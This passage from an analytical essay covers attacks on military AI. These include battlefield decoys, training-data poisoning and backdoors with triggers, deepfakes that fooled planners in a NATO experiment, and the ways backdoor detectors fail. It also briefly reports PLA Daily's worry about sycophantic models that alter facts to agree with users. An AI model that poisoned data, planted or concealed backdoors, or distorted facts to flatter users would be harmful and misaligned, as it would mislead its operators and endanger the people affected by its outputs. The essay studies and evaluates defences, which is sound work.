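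The decoys wasted Blue's ammunition and exposed Blue to attack, because guns reveal their position when they fire. This exposure can make decoys useful even against an enemy who knows about them. Suppose a battery always destroys its target but has a 40 per cent chance of being destroyed in return each time it fires. If both sides' batteries are equally valuable, firing is worthwhile only when more than 40 per cent of the apparent targets are real. In the earlier example of 100 launchers and 300 decoys, only a third of the flagged objects were real. A commander who knew this would hold fire, and the real launchers would survive.

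The exercise is weak evidence about AI. Singer and Graham give neither its date nor a source. Both forces were Chinese, so Blue's targeting software was presumably Chinese too, and nothing is known about its quality. The account doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of the sensors or the officers who ordered the fire. Exercise control decided which guns counted as destroyed, and the account mentions no comparison run without decoys. Armies also have good reason to publicise exercises where a clever trick worked. The story is much better evidence that the PLA practises this kind of deception than that the deception would work against an American system.

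### Proposals from other countries

Australian writers have been unusually open about wanting to deceive an enemy's AI. In a 2020 article in The Forge, Jacob Simpson proposed a counter-AI strategy aimed mainly at making enemy commanders lose trust in their own system. He thought one successful deception might damage that trust permanently. He offered no evidence for this, but even a temporary loss of trust could create a lot of extra work. If officers responded by spending one extra minute on each of 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, they would need about 17 more people to keep up.

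A later essay in The Forge argues that Australia should concentrate on breaking its adversaries' AI because it can't afford to build as much AI as they do. It proposes two concepts, "Data Deserts" and "Inverse Logic", to exploit AI's dependence on data and on predictable behaviour. The essay badly overstates the spending gap. Its figure for China's AI spending in 2022, about $242 billion, is listed in its own table as China's whole defence budget. In the same table, China's annual spending on AI research for defence is $0.3 billion to $1.6 billion. The Australian fund used for comparison is about $50 million a year, so the gap is still large. The Australian Department of Defence publishes The Forge, but Simpson's article carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the department's position.

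In *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, published in a Taiwanese navy journal, the Taiwanese author 張 is particularly worried about prediction. He writes that Chinese decision systems can fill in missing parts of the battlefield picture, so they could find forces that Taiwan has hidden to preserve them and anticipate its unconventional tactics. Like the Australian articles, the paper offers a proposal, recommending that the navy develop ways to pollute the systems' data and lure them into false conclusions.

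*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a Lieber Institute post, argues that the United States should secretly poison the training data of adversaries' AI under the law that governs covert operations. Other American writers concentrate on their own side's weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence, Real Risks* (Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, 2022), an essay in an Army Cyber Institute series, discusses the vulnerabilities of military AI, but it too is marked as unofficial opinion. In The Cipher Brief's *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official claims that attacks on AI are often developing faster than American defences.

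The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* is closer to an official view because NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist was a partner in the study. It uses the same three targets as the PLA: data, algorithms and computing power. The researchers interviewed experts, held a workshop in Washington and worked through imagined scenarios. They concluded that military AI's vulnerabilities are not fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, but that the consequences become more serious once an alliance depends on AI to make decisions. They also found that people are more vulnerable than any of the three targets, because people fall for phishing, have biases and may lose skills as they delegate work to machines.

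The study also notes that complex systems fail by themselves. An army whose software suddenly performs badly may not be able to tell whether an enemy interfered. It might then blame an enemy for an ordinary fault, or spend weeks looking for a fault while an enemy continues to interfere. The study makes recommendations to NATO's leaders but does not set doctrine.

None of these texts documents a fielded weapon that corrupts an enemy's model. The methods armies are known to have, such as decoys, camouflage and jamming, also work against sensors and people. A successful covert operation would probably stay secret, so the lack of public cases doesn't prove there have been none. But DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they have complete control of the data and can see inside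 the model.

### How false data reaches a decision-support system

False data can enter a decision-support system through the examples engineers use to train a model or the reports the model processes in operation. In Kott and Milks's formula, $S' = F(R(D(S)))$, false reports change the input to the software $F$, while poisoned training data change $F$ itself.

An enemy can reach a model's live inputs more easily than its training data. Maven's live inputs, for example, include radar and radio signals, and an enemy decides when its own radars and radios transmit. But the enemy usually has to keep up a false signal for as long as the deception is meant to last. Poisoned training data can distort every prediction until engineers discover the problem and retrain the model. However, the enemy has to plant the data before training, perhaps years before a war, without knowing whether anyone will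 use it.

The damage from poisoning depends on how much a model can learn. Suppose a simple model stores only the average temperature of enemy launchers, which is 10 degrees above their surroundings. If 5 per cent of the training examples falsely show no difference, the average falls to 9.5 degrees, which hardly matters. A model with millions of adjustable numbers can learn something false about one rare kind of input and still be right about everything else. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise even a large model. The poisoning creates a blind spot that, like the camouflage nets, hardly affects the model's average accuracy.

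Simpson suggests that an enemy might mislead a warning system without touching its data, by misleading the intelligence service, because engineers would have to simulate much of the training data from intelligence assessments. Simpson expects this advantage to disappear soon after a war starts, as the system learns from real events. But a system that keeps learning from live inputs also learns from false ones, and Simpson warns that it could gradually come to classify abnormal behaviour as normal. Frequent retraining therefore corrects outdated assumptions but also gives the enemy more opportunities to introduce false ones.

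Chinese writers know that their own systems have the same weakness. PLA Daily (May 2020) warned that algorithms based on big data were still fragile when exposed to "poisonous data", and that armies routinely try to penetrate and sabotage a potential enemy's systems. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes Chinese experts' worries about how the PLA collects and manages data and tests its systems.

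Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University notes in Military Times' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) that the PLA also has much less real data from military operations than the US armed forces. The PLA may therefore have to rely more on exercises and simulations, which would make Simpson's indirect kind of poisoning more relevant. Some errors also occur without enemy action. Liu's *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* reports that PLA Daily is worried about models that alter facts to agree with their users.

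### Why more sources mean more exposure

Decision-support systems generally become more useful as they take in more data, so armies want to combine secret intelligence with commercial and public information. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that combining these sources also makes the systems more vulnerable. An enemy can put false information into a public source by publishing a forged document or an AI-generated picture from anywhere in the world, whereas deceiving a secret sensor requires doing something the sensor can detect.

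The number of sources matters as well. If a system had 150 sources, roughly as many as Maven, and each had a 1 per cent chance of containing planted information, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1 - 0.99^{150} \approx 0.78.$$

Comparing extra sources can also expose a falsehood, but only if the sources don't copy one another. Suppose two sources each report a false cargo on 10 per cent of ships. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same ship only 1 per cent of the time. If both repeat the same false story, that rises to 10 per cent, and an officer will think that one has confirmed the other. Software that merges all the reports into a single assessment can make it hard to see that two of them have the same origin.

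China would face this problem too. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of PLA procurement requests, finds that the PLA wants AI systems that process vast amounts of open-source data to support strategic decisions. CSET warns that this could complicate signalling and crisis management. For example, an American statement meant for Chinese diplomats might also feed into a Chinese forecast of American behaviour.

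Civilians also use commercial data, so an operation meant to fool a targeting system could do harm elsewhere. Homeland Security News Wire mentions economic losses, civilian casualties and escalation. False data can enter an AI system during training or operation, and in May 2025 the National Security Agency's AI security centre released joint guidance on securing the data that organisations use for both (NSA, 2025).

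### The Chinese ship

One reported mistake shows how serious the consequences could be. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship because an AI system had led analysts to believe it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had access to signals intelligence and open-source data.

The account doesn't name the ship or give a date, and no fuller report seems to be public. It presents the incident as an example of the risk of combining different kinds of data, but it doesn't establish that the open-source data caused the error. The intercepted signals may have been ambiguous, or the analysts may have read too much into the system's output. It is also unclear what stopped the boarding.

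The error almost led American forces to board a Chinese ship on false grounds. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone planted false information, so the incident is not an example of an attack. But someone who could cause such an error on purpose might provoke a confrontation between two countries without using force.

### The NATO deepfake experiment

An enemy can also mislead the people who use a model instead of the model itself. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that several PLA procurement requests seek technology to make deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated images, videos or audio. The Georgetown researchers who analysed the requests say the PLA considers deepfakes an effective way to manipulate how adversaries perceive a situation and make decisions. The requests show what the PLA wants to buy or test,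 which may differ from what it has.

NATO uses the term "cognitive warfare" for attempts to manipulate what people think. NATO Allied Command Transformation (2024) presents the alliance's concept for dealing with such attempts as a defence against disinformation, and Small Wars Journal reports that the concept has since been approved. In late 2025, two NATO bodies ran an experiment on cognitive warfare with Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Rauschenbach, the company's head of public sector business, gives the public account in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*.

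Experienced military planners worked through a fictional crisis under time pressure. They received detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat, as well as deepfakes made by Reality Defender. Rauschenbach writes that the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of a single fabricated news video and ordered military action because of it. If so, a correct prediction does not protect a force when an enemy can persuade the officer to disregard it.

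Rauschenbach calls the results unequivocal, but doesn't say how many planners took part or how many of them ordered an attack, and doesn't mention a comparison group that received the same reports without the deepfakes. Without one, readers can't tell how much difference the video made. If six planners in ten ordered an attack after seeing it, but three in ten would have done so anyway, the video changed the decisions of about three in ten. The planners also had to deal with misleading AI analysis tools, which may have contributed to their mistakes. People may also be more willing to order an attack on a fictional region than on a real one.

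The company, which sells automated deepfake detection, concludes that NATO needs it at every level of command. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies entirely on the company's account but adds the stronger claim that experienced planners are no better than anyone else at spotting deepfakes. Rauschenbach reports no comparison between planners and other people that could support this claim.

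## Which defences hold when the enemy adapts?

Decoys, poisoned data and deepfakes all have countermeasures, but people mostly test these against attacks they already know. An enemy who adapts will look for new ones, so defences that depend on predicting the next attack are weaker than they appear in tests. Combining sensors and checking random samples by hand don't depend on such predictions, but they produce more false alarms or take up analysts' time.

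### Training on the enemy's tricks

Adversarial training adds manipulated examples, with correct labels, to the training data. Engineers can collect the examples from the battlefield, or they can attack their own model, train it on the results and attack it again. In the notation used earlier, they look for the model numbers $\theta$ that make

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

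as small as possible. For each picture $x_i$, the maximum is the worst damage that any change $\delta$ from the set $S$ can do. The engineers decide what belongs in $S$. If they include every pattern of paint but no shipping containers, the training gives no protection against containers.

Adversarial training can work well against a known trick. RAND's radar model recovered almost completely once Zhang and colleagues had trained it on images with metal reflectors. KataGo also learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but then lost to new versions of the ring attack. An army that relies on adversarial training therefore has to notice new tricks quickly. Zhang and colleagues compare this to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radio and radar. The side that quickly noticed a failure, withdrew the equipment and issued something better had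 the advantage. They expect that developing a countermeasure for an AI system would take days to weeks and that installing it could take hours. They don't estimate how long it would take to notice the attack, which depends on luck and on how often someone checks.

DARPA's GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) sought more general defences. When it began, existing defences protected only against specific attacks that their designers had defined in advance, according to DARPA (2019). The programme produced Armory, a platform where researchers can test a defence against known attacks and then change the scenario (DARPA, 2021). DARPA's *GARD* also lists a software toolbox, a dataset for studying printed patches and teaching material from Google. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), DARPA official Matt Turek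 says GARD built "state-of-the-art defenses" and passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. The Pentagon requested $10 million for the programme in 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. GARD's clearest legacy is better tools for testing, since none of these accounts gives an error rate for a defence facing an attack it wasn't designed for.

Defences of this kind can also make a model worse at its ordinary task, as the nine rounds of attack and defence did to KataGo. Zhang and colleagues shuffled the pixels of every picture before the model classified it, in a way that an enemy would find hard to copy. This made the attacks much less effective, but the model's accuracy also fell by 20 per cent. For aerial pictures, they suggest the gentler method of analysing each one at several sizes, since a patch that works at one size is unlikely to work at all of them.

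### Combining sensors

Suppose that a disguise fools an optical detector 70 per cent of the time and a thermal detector 20 per cent of the time. Each detector also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of ordinary lorries. If either detector may raise the alarm, the enemy has to fool both. When their failures are independent, this happens

$$0.7\times 0.2 = 0.14$$

of the time. But the failures may coincide, so that every launcher that fools the thermal detector also fools the optical one. The enemy then fools both 20 per cent of the time, which is no better for the defender than using the thermal detector alone. The false-alarm rate with independent errors is

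$$1-0.95^2 = 0.0975.$$

A stricter rule, under which both detectors have to agree, nearly eliminates false alarms but lets most of the disguised launchers escape:

| An alarm requires | Missed launchers, if errors are independent | Missed launchers, if errors coincide | False alarms, if errors are independent | False alarms, if errors coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Either detector** | 14% | 20% | 9.75% | 5% |
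| **Both detectors** | 76% | 70% | 0.25% | 5% |

The second detector is hardly worth adding against this disguise. Among 10 disguised launchers and 1,000 lorries, the thermal detector alone would on average find 8 launchers and wrongly flag 50 lorries. Adding the optical detector would raise those averages to 8.6 launchers and 97.5 lorries. The second detector becomes useful when the enemy adapts, for example by switching to a net that blocks heat. If the net fools the thermal detector 90 per cent of the time and the optical one 30 per cent, the thermal detector alone would miss 90 per cent of the launchers, while the pair would miss 27 per cent if their failures were independent.

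Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors because a printed patch over a target would not fool radar or a system that analyses intercepted signals. They support this with reasoning and a case study, not an experiment. In the case study, an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, although it had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before impact. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movements. Two of the three sensors failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote among them would not have prevented her death.

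Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but an enemy would look for disguises that make several sensors fail together, such as a closed shed, or that exploit how the software combines their readings. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a running record of each object and matches new detections to it, even if the object's label changes. Uber made a similar change after the crash, and the investigators reported that the new version would have prevented it.

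### Declining to decide

A system can also pass an input to a person, instead of labelling it, when the input differs too much from the model's training data. It needs a way to measure that difference, because the model's confidence in its answer can be as misplaced as KataGo's was.

RAND's audio test gives some evidence for the method. Zhang and colleagues plotted normal and manipulated voice recordings by their main statistical differences. Recordings with added static, a lower volume or a reduced sampling rate formed separate groups, so an army with a large collection of normal recordings could notice them. The optimised attack was much harder to tell apart from normal recordings, but it had also done less damage than static or a reduced sampling rate. The metal reflectors in the radar test are also easy to notice, because they make bright spots that simple software can find. An operator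 can then send a camera to look.

The drawback is that analysts have to check the unfamiliar vehicles. Suppose drones record 10,000 vehicles a day and analysts can examine 300. If 2 per cent look unfamiliar, the analysts can check all 200. If the enemy puts odd paint on wrecks and cheap decoys until 10 per cent look unfamiliar, the analysts can check fewer than a third of them. They could raise the threshold for what counts as unfamiliar, but then some of the strange vehicles would again get unreliable labels from the software.

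An enemy who only wants to get a lorry past a drone benefits as much if the model labels it "unknown" as if it labels it "not a lorry", unless somebody checks what the model couldn't identify.

### Tracking where data came from

Tracking provenance means recording where every training picture and borrowed model came from, and who has changed it since. If a source turns out to be poisoned, engineers can remove everything that came from it and retrain. They can't use the records to detect a decoy in a genuine photograph taken by a trusted drone and labelled in good faith. An enemy could also recruit an insider with permission to change the data.

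In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend checking where data and models come from, but consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the public data and outside models that developers use. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency IARPA, therefore concentrated on inspecting finished models for backdoors. These are hidden flaws that make a model misbehave only when a certain trigger, such as a particular sticker, appears.

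TrojAI's teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers. It is fast but becomes less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input pattern that produces a suspicious answer. It needs much more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's contests.

A recovered trigger is more useful if a person can tell what it shows. The programme's researchers entered a tool called FEUD in a public competition to recover triggers from an image model. Survey participants then chose a description of each recovered trigger from eight options. They were right 92 per cent of the time for a clownfish and 82 per cent for a smiley face, but only 5 per cent for a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. FEUD's designers built it mainly for patches, and most competing tools also did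 poorly on textures.

Detectors can fail when an attacker changes the backdoor slightly. In one round of tests on language models, four detectors perfectly separated clean models from tampered ones whose backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Researchers then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to random guessing. Detectors for an earlier set of question-answering models lost much less accuracy in a similar test. Twelve models is a small sample, but an enemy with many chances to use a trigger might accept a less reliable backdoor that is harder to find.

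Backdoor detectors raise false alarms because a misleading cue that a model has learned by accident, like the gravel under the missile launchers, can look much like a planted weakness. Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains unsolved. They worry most about large language models, which have too many possible inputs for existing methods to search. The programme did not evaluate models with more than seven billion parameters, which leaves out the largest commercial ones.

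### Acting unpredictably on predictions

An army can also make its forecasts harder to exploit by not always acting on them. In game theory, a guard who chooses between roads at random limits the raider's gains whatever the raider knows. The guard can combine this with a prediction model. Suppose the model predicts road A, and the guard goes there on half of such nights and chooses at random on the others. A raider who takes road A out of habit gains 0.375 a night, compared with 0.75 if the guard always chooses at random. A raider who has worked out the forecast and takes road B gains 0.875. Compared with always choosing at random, the guard risks losing an extra 0.125 a night for the chance of saving 0.375.

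The same policy is a bad idea when the model predicts road B. A raider who anticipates the guard's move can take the more valuable road A and gain 1.875. So the defender should follow a forecast less often when doing so would leave something important unguarded.

Irregular responses also make it harder for an enemy to infer what a model has recognised, but they mean that an army will sometimes ignore a correct forecast. Randomness doesn't improve the model's detection either. If software can't detect a launcher under a net, randomising the response won't reveal it. An enemy can also create an option that the defence doesn't cover, such as by building a third, unguarded road.

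### Red teams and required tests

A red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat its own side's system. These tests come closest to the real problem because the attackers can change their methods when one fails. The ring attack on KataGo was discovered in this kind of test.

Military AI has had little testing like this. DARPA's *SABER* describes a programme that started after GARD, and calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown". DARPA quotes the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, as saying that there is no well-developed way to assess AI systems already in use for such weaknesses. SABER is meant to create a red team that can do this. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for part of the work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

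In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. The plan for DARPA's SABER programme is four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with uncrewed ground vehicles and then a similar period with drones. DARPA does not appear to have published results. Even if SABER succeeded, it would leave a large gap, because it does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven.

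The Pentagon's rules have a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not apply to software that recommends targets to people. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 provides for a team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, but the framework did not exist when they wrote. They want the Pentagon to fund more testing in the meantime and to name one person accountable for each engagement in which AI helped select the target.

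A red team may share its own army's assumptions about how an enemy fights, so a real enemy could still try something the team never considered. A list of the weaknesses the team finds would also be very useful to an enemy who stole it.

### What people notice and what they miss

People can see through some tricks that defeat a model. In an example from DARPA, a self-driving car's software misread an altered stop sign as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, but a human driver would have read it easily. A person will likewise recognise a striped lorry as a lorry.

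But someone has to look. If reviewers only check the targets that software has flagged, they may catch decoys, but they will never see a launcher that the software missed. Human review is therefore much weaker against hiding than against false targets. An army can improve it by having people watch a random sample of the video in which the software found nothing. Suppose a new net hides lorries in 50 video clips a week, and analysts watch 1 per cent of the supposedly empty clips. The chance that they watch at least one of the 50 is

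$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 0.39.$$

Over four weeks it rises to 87 per cent if the enemy keeps using the net, though the analysts would still have to spot the lorry.

Speed makes careful review harder. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a human process that might identify 100 targets a year with an AI system that could produce 50 a day. If a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing the human process's targets takes 50 hours a year, while reviewing the AI system's takes 25 hours a day.

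Critics often worry about automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested for both with a replica of a real targeting system. According to the study's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel found no automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if many civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed this difference.

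Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study. The result also concerns people's willingness to approve strikes, not their ability to notice bad advice. If the enemy has planted a false signal, a system that gives detailed information will include that signal in its evidence, and the officer may find the recommendation more convincing.

Another experiment did measure whether people follow wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. They then received a recommendation, sometimes deliberately wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 young people with some university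 education, from nine countries, who did the same task in 2022.

When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and the others about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for differences between the groups and come from the easier rounds, where people could check the answer themselves. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better performance, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task itself, getting 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the others got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

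Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include cases in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

The experiment tested whether people accept a wrong recommendation, but not whether they fail to act when the machine raises no alarm. For an army whose enemy is hiding, this is a more important limit, because a successful disguise would cause the second kind of error.

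The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively as when told that testing was still under way. This is sensible if the tests resemble the situation at hand, but a label based on last year's tests would encourage officers to trust a model that the enemy has since learned to fool. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people more often trust a machine when it is wrong if it has been consistently accurate before. An enemy who saves a new disguise for an important day could exploit the trust that officers have built up in the model.

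Distrusting a system can also be deadly. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. People can also fall for deception when no model is involved, as happened to the Russians who searched the trench at Kotlyne and, reportedly, to the planners who believed a deepfake in NATO's experiment.

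## Where does the contest between prediction and adaptation lead?

An army deploys a prediction model, and its enemy starts losing more vehicles. The enemy notices, guesses what is giving its units away, and changes it. The model then performs worse until the army notices, collects examples of the new behaviour, retrains the model and redeploys it, after which the enemy's losses rise again.

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, describes one such exchange in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). Ukraine developed acoustic sensors that located low-flying Russian drones. Russia muffled the drones, and Ukraine adjusted its detection algorithms. Kwik gives no dates or detection rates, so the example doesn't show which side gained the advantage.

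### What sets the pace

Let $A$ be the time from the installation of a model until the enemy has adapted to it, and $R$ the time from then until the army has a working replacement. If the model works perfectly during $A$ and not at all during $R$, it works for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{A}{A+R}.$$

If both take eight weeks, the model works half the time. If the army cuts $R$ to four weeks, the model works two thirds of the time. But if the enemy meanwhile learns to adapt in two weeks, the model works one third of the time, even though the army's engineers have become twice as fast.

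If RAND's researchers are right that engineers can develop and install a countermeasure within weeks, noticing the problem and labelling new examples could take up most of $R$. Labels are easy to get when air defences shoot down a drone, because the wreckage shows whether it carried a warhead. But if a launcher stays hidden in a tunnel, there is no picture to label. The Ukrainian veteran whose company develops decoys writes in War on the Rocks that a new decoy can fool a classifier for a time that is "unknown but likely short", because opponents retrain it. This is plausible for decoys that leave wreckage, but less so for disguises that nobody discovers.

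Updating also takes longer when the model is on thousands of drones in crates instead of one server. In a long war, the enemy may adapt faster as it learns how the other side's equipment works. AP's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) quotes Thomas Withington of the British defence institute RUSI as saying that after years of fighting, Russia's air defences have largely "given up their secrets".

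The cost of each change also matters, because a side that can change cheaply can do so often. The air war over Ukraine provides the best public figures on this, although much of that evidence concerns radar and human crews, not AI.

### Decoys and interceptors

Russia sends unarmed decoys into Ukraine alongside Shahed attack drones. The decoys are made of foam or wood and carry a lens that gives them a radar signature similar to an armed drone's. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) reports that Ukrainian air defences can't tell the decoys from armed drones. It prices a Gerbera decoy at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) reports that Russia launched 5,131 drones that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. About 40 per cent were therefore decoys.

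How much a decoy achieves depends on what the defender fires at it. The table uses prices from Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building drone tsunami in 2026* (2026) and assumes that a decoy costs $2,500 and the defender needs one shot.

| Ukraine fires | Price | Ukraine spends, per dollar of decoy |
|---|---|---|
| **A Patriot missile** | about $4 million | about $1,600 |
| **An interceptor drone** | $3,000–5,000 | $1.20–2.00 |

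Ukraine needs its Patriots for ballistic missiles, so the first row mostly shows what Ukraine has to avoid. By the end of last winter, interceptor drones accounted for about 30 per cent of the Russian drones Ukraine destroyed, according to a Ukrainian commander quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). An adviser to the defence minister said that one type, the P1-Sun, had made more than 3,000 kills in 2026 by late April (*Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026*, Euromaidan Press, 2026).

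Cheap interceptors also reduce the need for good predictions. If $p$ is the chance that an object is armed, $D$ the damage an armed drone would do, and $c$ the price of an interceptor that never misses, shooting is worthwhile when

$$p\,D > c.$$

If an armed drone would do $1 million of damage and an interceptor costs $3,000, then $p$ only has to exceed 0.3 per cent. Against a wave of 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, a classifier that recognised every decoy but mistook 5 per cent of the armed drones for decoys would save 40 interceptors, worth $120,000. It would also let through three armed drones, which would do $3 million of damage, so Ukraine would do better to shoot at everything.

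That conclusion no longer holds when interceptors or crews run short. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) points out that Ukraine's mobile air-defence teams are cheap to equip but need many people because each team covers only a small area. C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026) reports that Russia uses decoys to overload detection as well as to exhaust interceptors. If a crew has time to attack only one of two objects, it needs to know which one is armed.

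Russia has responded to the interceptors by fitting some drones with infrared spotlights at the back to blind the interceptors' pilots, and some with missiles to shoot back, according to C4ISRNET. Jet engines appear to have made the biggest difference. In July, Frontliner wrote that the new jet-powered Shaheds reached 500 kilometres an hour and that interceptor drones couldn't shoot them down. Skyfall, which makes the P1-Sun, also told Breaking Defense that the jet-powered Shaheds were a problem for its kind of drone (*How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively*, 2026).

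By the week of 22 to 28 November, jets made up nearly 60 per cent of the more than 1,900 drones Russia launched, according to Ukrainian figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. Ukraine says it stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the other drones. That left 255 jets and roughly 70 others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*), so jets were nearly 80 per cent of the drones Ukraine failed to stop. The 77 per cent counts jets stopped by any means, including aircraft and missiles, so it doesn't show whether interceptor drones can now catch jets.

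The jets also show that an enemy can make a correct prediction useless without deceiving anyone. Even if the defenders recognise a jet immediately, they still need something fast enough to hit it.

### When a failed prediction still pays off

Switching to jet engines may have reduced the number of drones Russia launches. Frontliner counted 8,150 launches in May and 5,749 in June, and suggests that the switch at the factories may have contributed to the fall, along with depleted stocks, Ukrainian attacks on the factories and shortages of parts. If so, the interceptors helped reduce Russian launches even where they can no longer catch the newest drones.

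The same can be true of a prediction model. Suppose an enemy's daytime supply columns deliver 1,000 tonnes a day to the front, and a model helps drones destroy ten lorries a day. The enemy switches to small groups that drive at night on side roads, and now loses one lorry a day but delivers only 600 tonnes. Measured by lorries destroyed, the model has become 90 per cent less useful. But the troops at the front receive 40 per cent less than they would if the enemy could still drive in columns without fear of attack.

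A rational enemy adapts only when adapting harms it less than accepting the losses, so the army using the model gains less than it would if the enemy changed nothing. The army still gains something because adapting still harms the enemy, but statistics on the model's accuracy don't measure this gain.

RUSI describes a similar effect of Ukraine's long-range drones. Russia stops most of them, but it has moved air defences deeper into the country to protect its refineries. This leaves fewer near the front, so more Ukrainian drones reach the supply routes there. Iran's launchers may be another example. Most of them apparently survived, but launches fell sharply, and a launcher can't fire while it is in a tunnel.

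This argument could be used to excuse almost any failure, so it needs a fair comparison. Iran's losses in firepower may have been temporary if it was saving missiles for later. An enemy may also end up stronger after adapting, for example if its units learn to fight without a headquarters. And it might have dispersed anyway because people were watching it on drone video. In the road game, the guard who followed the model did better than no guard, but worse than one who stayed on road A.

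### Hiders and finders

If both sides keep improving, AI might help one of them more than the other. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that it favours the side that hides, because that side knows its own forces and can model them in detail, while the finder has to work with incomplete and possibly false data. In the past, armies planned deception haphazardly, and commanders hesitated to spend resources on tricks that might not work. Geist and Blumenthal think machine learning can make deception more systematic.

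Geist and Blumenthal's main example is the generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes fakes, another tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. Engineers have used the technique to make realistic pictures of people who don't exist. Geist and Blumenthal expect it could also imitate the signals of important military targets, or produce data that neither people nor software can interpret. Detecting fakes would be hard because it requires genuine examples for comparison, and the deceiving side could add flaws to its real radio traffic to make it look fake. They use the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners that would combine such methods with decoys and real equipment.

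The opposing view, that surveillance will defeat hiding, is older. In 1996, the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the earth's surface. That period has ended and the prediction has not fully come true, since Iran still has mobile launchers. But the argument is stronger now than it was in 1996. Drones and satellites are cheaper and cover more places more often, and software can search all the data they produce. A hidden unit has to avoid every sensor all day, because one good detection may be enough to locate it. Corn's *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* cites Christian Brose of the defence company Anduril, who has written that hiding will become far harder as the world turns into "one giant sensor".

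If finding forces becomes easier than hiding them, anything that moves or gathers should soon be found and destroyed, and the side with better sensors should win quickly. Geist and Blumenthal's argument implies that more sensors will bring more data without much more certainty, and that governments will no longer be able to judge who is stronger.

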